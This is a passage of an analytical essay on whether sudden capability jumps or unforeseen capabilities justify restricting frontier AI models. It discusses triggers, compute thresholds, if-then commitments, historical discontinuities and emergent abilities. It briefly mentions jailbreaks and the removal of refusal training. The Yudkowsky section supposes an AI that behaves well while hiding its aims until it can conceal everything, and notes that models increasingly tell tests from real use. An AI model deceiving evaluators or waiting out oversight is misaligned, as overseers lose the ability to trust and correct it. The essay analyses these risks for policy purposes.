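# Sudden gains and unpredictability as grounds for restricting AI capabilities

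## What can be restricted, and what can trigger a restriction

AI companies sometimes withhold a model or some of its capabilities, and governments sometimes require them to. A restriction here means any limit on training, using or releasing a model, or on opening particular features of it. The usual ground for a restriction is evidence of danger. Some people think a restriction could also be justified because a capability arrived as a sudden large gain, or because even specialists had not foreseen it, before anyone had shown the model to be harmful. People disagree about whether these are good grounds, partly because they don't distinguish between the different things a developer can restrict, or between the different conditions for restricting them.

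Suppose a developer has just finished a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Routine testing shows that it can read compiled programs, which are machine instructions that people can barely follow, and explain in plain language what each one does. It succeeds on 71 of 100 test programs. Its predecessor succeeded on 6, and the company's forecasters had expected the new model to succeed on between 10 and 20. Security engineers would find the tool useful because much of the software they defend comes without readable source code. Criminals might find it useful too, but nobody at the company has got the model to break into anything. The launch is three weeks away. Should the developer impose a hold, meaning a temporary restriction, and if so, on what?

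### How developers build and measure a model

Nobody at the company wrote the machine-code skill into the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build such systems in stages. In pretraining, they expose a neural network to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and reward it for desirable outputs, such as a maths answer that a program can verify. Then they connect it to tools like a web browser and add software that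 lets it plan and act over many steps.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a starker version in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). On his account, pretraining creates the abilities and later techniques mostly draw them out. GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively, and OpenAI then deliberately developed that ability, which led to modern reasoning models. So an ability can surprise people when pretraining produces it, and again when someone finds out how to bring it out. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller or less trained models lack it and give no sign that it is coming.

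The measure closest to pretraining is loss, also called log-perplexity: the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that developers kept out of its training. If the model gave probability p₁ to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the next, and so on over N tokens, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which works out at a perplexity of 2.7: on average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 came in at about 0.91, or 2.5. Below 0.8, Pachocki writes, OpenAI saw transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and he stresses that it was not clear beforehand that they would appear there. The figures come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, according to Exame, in *Cientista-chefe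 da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), so they do not allow a direct comparison with models that another company tests on other data.

Benchmarks are closer to what people mean by a skill. Each is a fixed set of tasks with a score, which makes it easy to report. But a benchmark covers only the skills somebody thought to test, and it can't measure further gains once models get nearly everything right. Scores also rise when the questions leak into training data. The time horizon instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate, from research published before December 2025, that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months.

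Both kinds of test depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. If testers make too little effort, the results understate the model's capabilities. Even a careful test may mislead, because performance before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

### What a developer can hold back

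The earliest place to intervene is training. A developer can decline to start a large run or stop one partway, but it must then rely on forecasts and partial results because there is no finished model to examine. Existing models can also become more capable after training halts, as people keep finding better prompts, tools and post-training methods for them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The developer with the machine-code reader can no longer intervene during training, at least for this model.

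A model's developer is likely to be the first to use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, predicts this for the most advanced future systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that how a company uses a model internally shapes which products exist later, and when. A limit on internal use covers this activity, but the weights remain on a server where someone might steal them. The limit is also hard to define, because safety testing is itself a use of the model, and an exemption for "research" may also exempt operational systems that are labeled as research. Regulators have trouble checking compliance because they often need oversight powers to learn that a model is being used internally.

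By withholding a model, most people mean limiting its public release, which can be done to different degrees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and hosted access, in which users send requests to a model that stays on the provider's machines. The most open option is to publish the weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. Even the strictest limit on release leaves the developer free to use the model internally, including to help build the next one.

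The narrowest restriction is to release the model but block a single feature. Our developer could train the model to refuse machine-code requests, or put a filter in front of it. The ability would stay in the model, though. Users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can undo refusal training altogether, as Holden Karnofsky explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Filters can work better than that suggests. Karnofsky, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, believes a formal policy led the company to achieve a robustness to jailbreaks, for particular dangerous uses, that it would not have reached otherwise. But the developer has to know which feature to block. If the machine-code skill surprised everyone, the staff have some reason to wonder what else the model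 can do that no one has tested for.

### What can set a restriction off

A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that puts a restriction into force when it is met. Most existing company policies use level-based triggers, also called capability thresholds, which are met when a model can do a specified thing, regardless of how it gained that ability. A change-based trigger is met when capability has risen by a specified amount or at a specified rate. It is meant to detect jumps, which are gains far larger than the earlier trend on the same measure would have produced in the same time.

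A surprise-based trigger fires when a model's capabilities fall outside the forecast, so it needs a fairly detailed forecast on record. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), Pachocki expects new capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Whoever writes the rule has to decide beforehand whether such a capability would count as a surprise when the forecast was only that something new would appear.

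Input triggers depend on what went into a model, usually training compute. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about as many as 53,000 such chips perform in a week. The US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

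Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. It is also loosely related to ability through scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's loss to the computation, data and model size used in training. This relationship weakens as methods improve and the same ability takes fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this by counting better algorithms as more computation, but it is much harder to measure. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defends the plain count mainly as an easy way to identify potentially dangerous systems early, though imperfectly.

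The developer now faces four rules, one of each type, for the same new model. All the numbers are invented except the compute threshold, which is the European one.

| Trigger | Condition | The new model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-based | Breaks into a defended network unaided | Fails every attempt | No hold |
| Change-based | Time horizon more than triples since the last model | Rises from 6 hours to 11 | No hold |
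| Surprise-based | Any test score lands outside its forecast range | 71, against a forecast of 10 to 20 | Hold |
| Input | Training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations | 4 × 10²⁵ | Further review |

Small changes to the rules or the example change which rules are triggered. If the change-based rule were tied to the machine-code test, the rise from 6 to 71 would trigger it. If forecasters had predicted 60 to 80, the same model would not trigger the surprise-based rule. A model that gradually became able to break into networks over five versions, as forecast, would trigger only the level-based rule and the compute filter, though it might well be the most dangerous of all. The compute filter also gives little information about what is new in the model in the example, because it probably caught its predecessor too.

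OpenAI's loss figures supply a real instance of such disagreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on loss although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A change-based trigger tied to loss would have slept through all of it, and then might well have fired between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, where Mowshowitz sees a huge leap. (He allows that a change in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison.)

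Compute rules can also miss some capability gains. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much computation. That was reasonable in 2024, but it looks weaker now that, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, gains come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

### If-then commitments

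Level-based triggers gained much of their standing from the if-then commitment, in which a developer names a capability in advance and the safeguard it will require. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on the major companies to make such commitments, and Karnofsky developed the idea in two Carnegie papers in 2024. People tend to forget the second half of his formula, which is that the developer delays deployment, or development itself, until the safeguard is ready.

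His main example concerns weapons. The "if" is a model that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%. He pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot secure the weights this well should not even keep the model.

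The decisive experiment would involve releasing a weapon, so testers use substitutes, either laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless agent or questions about biology and chemistry, which are far cheaper. A model that does badly on the easy questions is presumably far from the dangerous capability, but one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore recommends a safety buffer between the level at which the developer acts and the level it regards as dangerous. The second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), adds "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. If a model passes those, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the capability, and the developer should arguably act as though the model has it.

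The same paper gives criteria for choosing the "if". There should be a plausible account of how the capability leads to harm, the safeguards should be hard to put in place, and the potential damage should be very large, meaning a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. The ability to read machine code would be unlikely to meet these criteria, and a capability that nobody has imagined cannot meet them. In the earlier paper, Karnofsky acknowledged that risks no one has thought of might matter more than the listed ones. He answered that many threats call for the same protections, such as strong security for model weights, so preparing for known threats also protects against some unknown ones. This seems right about theft, but it is less helpful in deciding whether to release a model with a new ability that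 nobody has studied.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by what they measure. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a given amount of harm. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a system can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI, and companies would have a motive to underestimate it. Capabilities are easier to test but are an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute is easier still to measure but a worse proxy. The paper therefore proposes using compute as a first filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards or a pause, with risk thresholds helping to set the capability thresholds.

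This scheme does not include jumps or surprises, but its treatment of compute suggests they could be used to select models for scrutiny. A measure that tracks risk loosely can still be good enough for that purpose, and a closer measure can then be used to decide what happens to the selected models. Using a jump or a surprise to block a release outright would need a further argument.

Some early advocates of level-based triggers have become less confident in them. Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first sets of if-then commitments, and Anthropic (2026) announced a third version in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) reports that one of the company's reasons was its incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would bring costly safeguards or a pause. Critics replied in the comments on Karnofsky's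 post about the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that a promise a company can rewrite at any time was never a commitment. Thresholds are also hard to define. Some researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) held that the more precisely one specifies a threshold, the less closely it matches the risk it should capture.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" between showing that a risk is low and showing that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky had once imagined a single line that a model would visibly cross, and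 he now thinks that was a mistake. The developer with the machine-code reader is in much the same position, except that its level-based rule concerns break-ins and doesn't cover a model that has only learned to read machine code.

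## What counts as a sudden jump in capability

The developer's new model scored 71 on the machine-code test, where its predecessor scored 6. Whether this was a sudden jump, as most people would say, depends on what score was expected, and two scores give very little basis for expecting any particular score. A trigger based on change therefore needs a rule for projecting scores from past results, and a threshold for how far above the projection a score must be to set it off.

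AI Impacts, a research project on how AI might develop, has made the most thorough attempt at such a rule. Its researchers looked for abrupt advances in other technologies, including pyramids and particle accelerators, to learn whether AI was likely to advance abruptly.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by the number of years of earlier progress that the same improvement would have taken, less the years that actually passed:

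size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier gain per year − years since the last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Measuring discontinuities in years makes it possible to compare technologies as different as bridges and bombs.

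The researchers began with advances that looked abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each one they chose a metric with historical data, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and decided whether past progress best fit a straight line, an exponential curve or several separate trends. They then compared each new data point with the earlier trend and measured how many years of progress at the old rate the jump represented. They called a discontinuity moderate if it represented 10 to 100 years of progress, and large if it represented more. Finally, they judged whether it was robust, meaning that the past trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation. They judged only 20 of the 88 discontinuities of ten years or more to be robust, and they acknowledge that this judgment is subjective.

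The earlier steps also involve judgement. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which in 1858 could carry a 98-word message in 16 hours when the fastest ships took over a week. Measured by the speed of sending a 140-character message, this was a discontinuity of 2,085 years. A ship was still faster for texts of more than about 1,400 words, so someone measuring the speed of long messages would have found no progress.

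The shape of the past trend can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Against an exponential trend in ship size, it came about 400 years early. But the size of British warships, which Grace uses as a stand-in for ships in general, had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

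The formula fails when a metric starts at zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a scooter brand, whose first scooter off the production line represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of those scooters. The researchers set such cases aside. They also discount metrics that nobody was trying to improve, and metrics so narrow that a broader one would show nothing unusual.

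These exclusions are a problem for the machine-code test, because it is narrow and earlier models scored close to zero on it. If each generation took a year and the model before the predecessor had scored 4, earlier progress would be 2 points a year, and the new gain of 65 points would be a discontinuity of 31.5 years. If that older model had answered one more of the test's 100 questions correctly, scoring 5, the discontinuity would be 64 years, about twice as large.

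### Jumps in the history of technology

By 2020 the project had examined 37 trends (38 according to its main page). It found ten events that clearly produced a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on at least one metric, and 53 that produced smaller or less certain jumps.

Nuclear weapons are the best known of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to roughly twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as about 7,000 years of progress. Grace gives several possible reasons for the jump: physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, the Manhattan Project spent the equivalent of $23 billion in 2018 money, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material to run.

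The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, a gain equal to about 350 years of progress in crossing speed at the earlier rate. Aircraft speed had improved without a sudden jump since 1903, but planes could not fly the 1,600 or so miles. When their range reached that distance, sixteen years of improvement in their speed raised the speed of the crossing all at once.

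The rest of the list shows that jumps do not reliably pick out the technologies that matter. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. The Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it was not much of a weapon. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet, the neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012, produced none in the error rate on the contest it entered. Grace concludes that being a big deal and being discontinuous are neither closely connected nor entirely unconnected. For a rule on AI, a jump is therefore at best a weak sign of importance, and it is not direct evidence of danger.

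At least one large, robust discontinuity appeared in 32% of the trends. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so this percentage is not the chance that a given technology will jump. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The data are also unreliable in places, and Grace expected further checking to change the details but not the broad outline.

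Fifteen trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. In 1987, for example, a new material raised the highest temperature at which anything superconducts by about 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it would matter a great deal to regulators if it holds up. A jump may be a reason to expect more fast progress, which is some argument for pausing to investigate.

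Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, contained a discontinuity of even ten years. AI Impacts also reviewed the arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, would arrive abruptly. None convinced it that the chance of an abrupt arrival was higher than the very low rate for technology in general, though it considers the question open. That assessment relied on an early count of about five verified discontinuities. Grace later wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

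### The method applied to recent models

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is better for testing the method on modern AI than any single benchmark because it combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for general capability. The most plausible candidate for a jump is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

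In the figures Epoch AI used in September 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126.2 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130.0, a gain of 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. Then o1-preview scored 135.8, a further gain of 5.8 points. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 1.9 years, but it took 0.2, so the discontinuity is 1.7 years.

This estimate depends on the index scores and the baseline period. An earlier edition of the index had GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1-preview at 135.9. With those scores, the earlier rate is 3.3 points a year and the gain is worth 1.8 years of progress, or about a year and a half after subtracting the time elapsed. Progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also unusually slow, since GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Two other baselines that Epoch AI has published give a much smaller jump.

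| Trend before o1-preview | Points a year | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, September 2026 figures | 3.0 | 1.7 years |
| The same two models, earlier edition | 3.3 | about 1.5 years |
| Line through record-setting non-reasoning models, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | about 0.5 years |
| Pace before April 2024, with data back to December 2021 | 8 | about 0.5 years |

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score were 120.8, earlier progress would have been much faster and the jump would shrink to 0.6 years. If it were 130.1, there would have been almost no earlier progress, and the formula would have no meaningful rate to divide by.

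None of these results comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year bar. At the rate of 3.0 points a year, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 161 to clear it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 in April 2026. AI therefore made more than ten years of progress at the old rate in nineteen months, yet no single release would have set off a ten-year trigger. A bar chosen for ships and explosives is probably too high for a field that moves this fast. But if regulators lower it to one year, the decision about o1-preview depends on which row of the table they use.

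Another test is whether a model falls outside the normal scatter around the trend, however many years ahead that puts it. For its non-reasoning line, Epoch AI gives a range in which the next record-setting model should fall nine times out of ten. In mid-September 2024 the range ran from about 127 to 138, so o1-preview was inside it. The full version of o1, released that December, scored 142.7, above the upper limit of about 139, although it was only 1.3 years ahead of the line. This test still relies on hindsight, because the line includes models released after both o1-preview and o1.

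Some critics doubt that such arithmetic on the index means much. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The statistical model that combines the benchmarks sets the spacing of the points. If that spacing is partly a convention, so is the claim that one 6-point step equals two years of earlier gains. This seems a serious problem for a legal threshold, but less so for a loose comparison. The conclusion that o1-preview fell far short of ten years of progress would hold even if the spacing were quite different.

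### Faster trends and private progress

A jump raises the level of a trend, while an acceleration raises its slope, and the two can be hard to tell apart for some time. In its newest analysis, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced almost linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. After o1, no record-setting model up to June 2026 added more than about 3 points to the record. The change in slope has therefore mattered far more than the initial jump. A trigger designed to detect only jumps would have missed the more important change.

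There may not have been a step at all. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability by fitting each curve to the data up to some date, checking its predictions for later models, then moving the date forward and repeating. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines fitted best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

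The timing is uncertain as well. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the acceleration on the index in April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out, and a similar acceleration in time horizons in October. The three measures that accelerated also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to improve. The acceleration may be smaller in other fields.

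Capability can also grow very fast without departing from its trend. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every few months, each doubling adds more hours than all the earlier ones combined. A graph of task length in hours then rises more and more steeply, even though every point fits the same exponential trend. Someone who thinks a large absolute gain is dangerous in itself will want a different trigger for restrictions from someone who worries about breaks in the trend.

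Some jumps exist only for people outside the AI companies. If no company had released anything between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 (August 2025), while work inside the companies continued unchanged, the public would have seen the index rise 20 points in one release. That is a jump equal to 5.5 years of progress at the old rate, although the technology would have been the same. Secrecy at OpenAI alone would have hidden much less, because xAI's Grok 4 had already scored 146.9 the month before GPT-5 scored 150. Private use before release is fairly common. For example, selected partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme used Claude Mythos Preview before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

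A trigger that compared each new model with the same company's last public one would fire more often for secretive companies. That might encourage openness, but a company could also avoid the trigger by releasing frequent minor versions. To measure progress in the technology itself, a regulator would need the scores of internal models, including those the company doesn't plan to sell.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

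Past trends cannot settle whether far more capable AI will arrive in sudden jumps. The best-known argument over this question is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual transformation like the Industrial Revolution.

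Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would already transform the world, so the most powerful system would arrive in a world that had changed a great deal. He therefore predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, a prediction that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss at length. In his view, usefulness tends to rise gradually because people work hard on whatever is valuable.

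AI Impacts illustrates the reasoning with guns. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, and the first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive. Bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly changed. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. Steady value for money is less reassuring if the worry is what a weapon can do, since a bomb's high price does not reduce the damage it can cause.

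Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a slightly worse AI. What he denies is that something with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor in Chicago went critical, there was a reactor that was almost critical, and it produced very little power. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a small amount of innovation to existing methods and still, in his view, broke the trend in Go performance. (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky later returned to this example, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of that jump.)

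Yudkowsky's best evidence is the comparison with chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but cannot build spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not optimising chimpanzees to be useful, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage. Abilities that nobody is optimising often change abruptly, so the human case may be weak evidence about technology. Yudkowsky answers that evolution still produced a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain that opened up many fields at once, from toolmaking to nuclear physics, so such changes must exist. In his words, one can "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

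That seems right, but showing that such a change is possible doesn't show that AI developers will come across one before gradual progress has transformed the economy. Yudkowsky allows that today's training methods may follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution did. Christiano's argument has a gap too, because it depends on developers optimising for the ability in question. They optimise for programming skill, but presumably not for the ability to deceive the people running the tests, so by Christiano's own reasoning progress in deception could be abrupt.

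A smooth graph offers limited reassurance. Yudkowsky argues that people can always find some quantity that was rising steadily before a sudden event. He expects economic growth to stay on trend until an AI abruptly ends the world. In one of his examples, an AI that wants to hide its actions has reason to behave well and wait while it can conceal only 95% of them, but has reason to act once it can conceal everything. Its skill at concealment might improve by only a few points in between, and an index of general capability would show nothing unusual.

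A defender of smooth trends can fairly ask which measurable quantity will jump, since a prediction that something unspecified will change suddenly is hard to test and harder to write into a rule. Sometimes the quantity is clear, as it was with the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, raised that speed by the equivalent of about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel very fast to get that far, so any missile with the range would also have the speed. Grace thinks that someone watching rocket speeds climb faster than aircraft speeds could plausibly have forecast the jump. That observer would have known the width of the ocean, and so roughly the speed a missile needed. OpenAI can also plot its models' loss, but nobody knows at what loss the next dangerous skill will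 appear.

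## What it means for a capability to be unpredictable to specialists

OpenAI doesn't know what its models will be able to do once their loss reaches 0.68. This is a fact about one company in late 2026, and better methods might change it. People who want to restrict unpredictable AI often mean something stronger, such as that no amount of study would have let anyone predict its capabilities. A regulator would need different evidence for the stronger claim, and a restriction based on it might last much longer.

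### Four claims about an unforeseen ability

The weakest claim is that no one forecast the ability. This is true of nearly everything a model can do, because people rarely write down forecasts for specific tasks, such as composing crosswords in Welsh. A missing forecast often means only that nobody was interested, and a rule that restricted every unforecast ability would restrict almost all abilities. Such a rule might work if developers had to publish forecasts for a set list of skills, but a missing forecast would then mainly show that the developer had broken the publishing requirement.

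Evidence that a capability was unpredictable is more informative if specialists tried to forecast it and got it wrong. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck says that at a conference eighteen months earlier, 80% of the mathematicians in the room thought scaled-up language models could not possibly solve open research problems. Models have since solved many. But those mathematicians were not necessarily experts in AI. People inside the AI companies probably expected more, although according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, progress was faster than even the researchers expected. A rule based on whether a capability surprised specialists therefore needs to define which specialists count.

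A failed forecast is probably the most workable basis for a restriction. Anyone can check a forecast that is on record, and a bad miss gives some reason to doubt the same people's other forecasts, including their forecast that the model is safe. But even perfectly calibrated forecasters will sometimes miss. Suppose the developer with the machine-code reader forecasts scores on 40 unrelated tests, giving each a range with a 90% chance of containing the result. On average, four scores will fall outside their ranges, and the chance that at least one does is over 98%. A rule that held a model whenever any score missed its range would stop practically every model. A score of 71 against a forecast of 10 to 20 is much stronger evidence of a problem than a score of 21 would be.

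Someone might claim instead that specialists could not have forecast the ability from what they knew. This is harder to establish because it requires showing that a better forecaster with the same evidence would also have failed. A critic can refute the claim by finding a method that correctly predicts the ability from the earlier data alone. But the critic has an unfair advantage, because someone who already knows the answer can try many methods and present the one that works. If the claim is true, the developer was not careless, and the reason for a hold is that more data or better methods might make the next forecast possible.

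The most extreme claim is that nobody can ever forecast such abilities. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) comes close to this. It suggests that a large enough model could in principle acquire an unbounded range of abilities, and cautions that dangerous ones could arrive without warning if no one can predict them. The claim might be an argument against building larger models at all, or for protections that work whatever the ability turns out to be. It can't justify restricting one new model and not another, because it applies equally to all of them. A hold based on this claim would also have no natural end, since nobody could ever supply the missing forecast.

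All four claims leave open what the forecasters missed. They may not have known whether a model would gain an ability, when it would, or how strong the ability would be. The developer's forecasters expected the new model to read some machine code, and were wrong only about how well. If the uncertainty is about timing, the developer can start testing early and keep testing. If it is about strength, the tests need enough hard questions that an unexpectedly good model doesn't get full marks. If nobody knows which ability will appear, the developer has nothing specific to test for or block, and can only restrict the whole model or strengthen its general protections.

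### Smooth loss and abrupt skills

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) argues that a model's overall quality can be predictable even when its particular skills are not. The scaling laws for loss are power laws, which appear as straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. They had held over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations. The paper compares individual skills to daily weather, which is harder to predict than the seasonal average.

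The arithmetic behind this is simple. Overall loss is a weighted average of the losses on different kinds of text:

overall loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

where each w is the share of tokens of that kind. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 2 to 0.1 because it has learned to add. Overall loss falls by 0.00019. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by about 0.08 on OpenAI's measure, so nobody would notice the change on a graph.

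Addition is one of the paper's examples. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters (weights) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Some of this abruptness may come from the wide gaps between the model sizes. That is less of a concern in a third example, where Google doubled the size of a programming model from 68 to 138 billion parameters. The share of its programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

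Two experiments in the paper concern harm. In one, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether defendants would reoffend, using data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They gave the models the same short descriptions that earlier researchers had given to human volunteers. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. It also had a similar racial bias. When the descriptions included race, the rate at which it wrongly predicted reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Without race in the descriptions, the ratio was 1.5. In the other experiment, the toxicity of the models' text, meaning how rude or disrespectful it was, rose smoothly with model size.

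Both harms grew with model size, and neither result looks much like a jump, so someone who had measured the smaller models could have extrapolated the trend. But nobody had set out to build a predictor of reoffending, and the researchers think nobody should use a language model as one. This is good evidence that a developer can release a model without knowing what it can do. It also supports the modest claim that no one forecast the ability, though it doesn't show that no one could have. A change-based trigger would probably have missed both harms, even if the tests had included them.

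Ganguli and colleagues also explain why developers train large models despite this unpredictability. A company can calculate roughly what a given reduction in loss will cost, and lower loss tends to improve performance on many tasks. That makes a large training run a fairly safe investment, even if nobody can list in advance the skills the model will gain.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

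The debate over emergent abilities began largely with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. The underlying idea, that a change in quantity can produce a change in quality, comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

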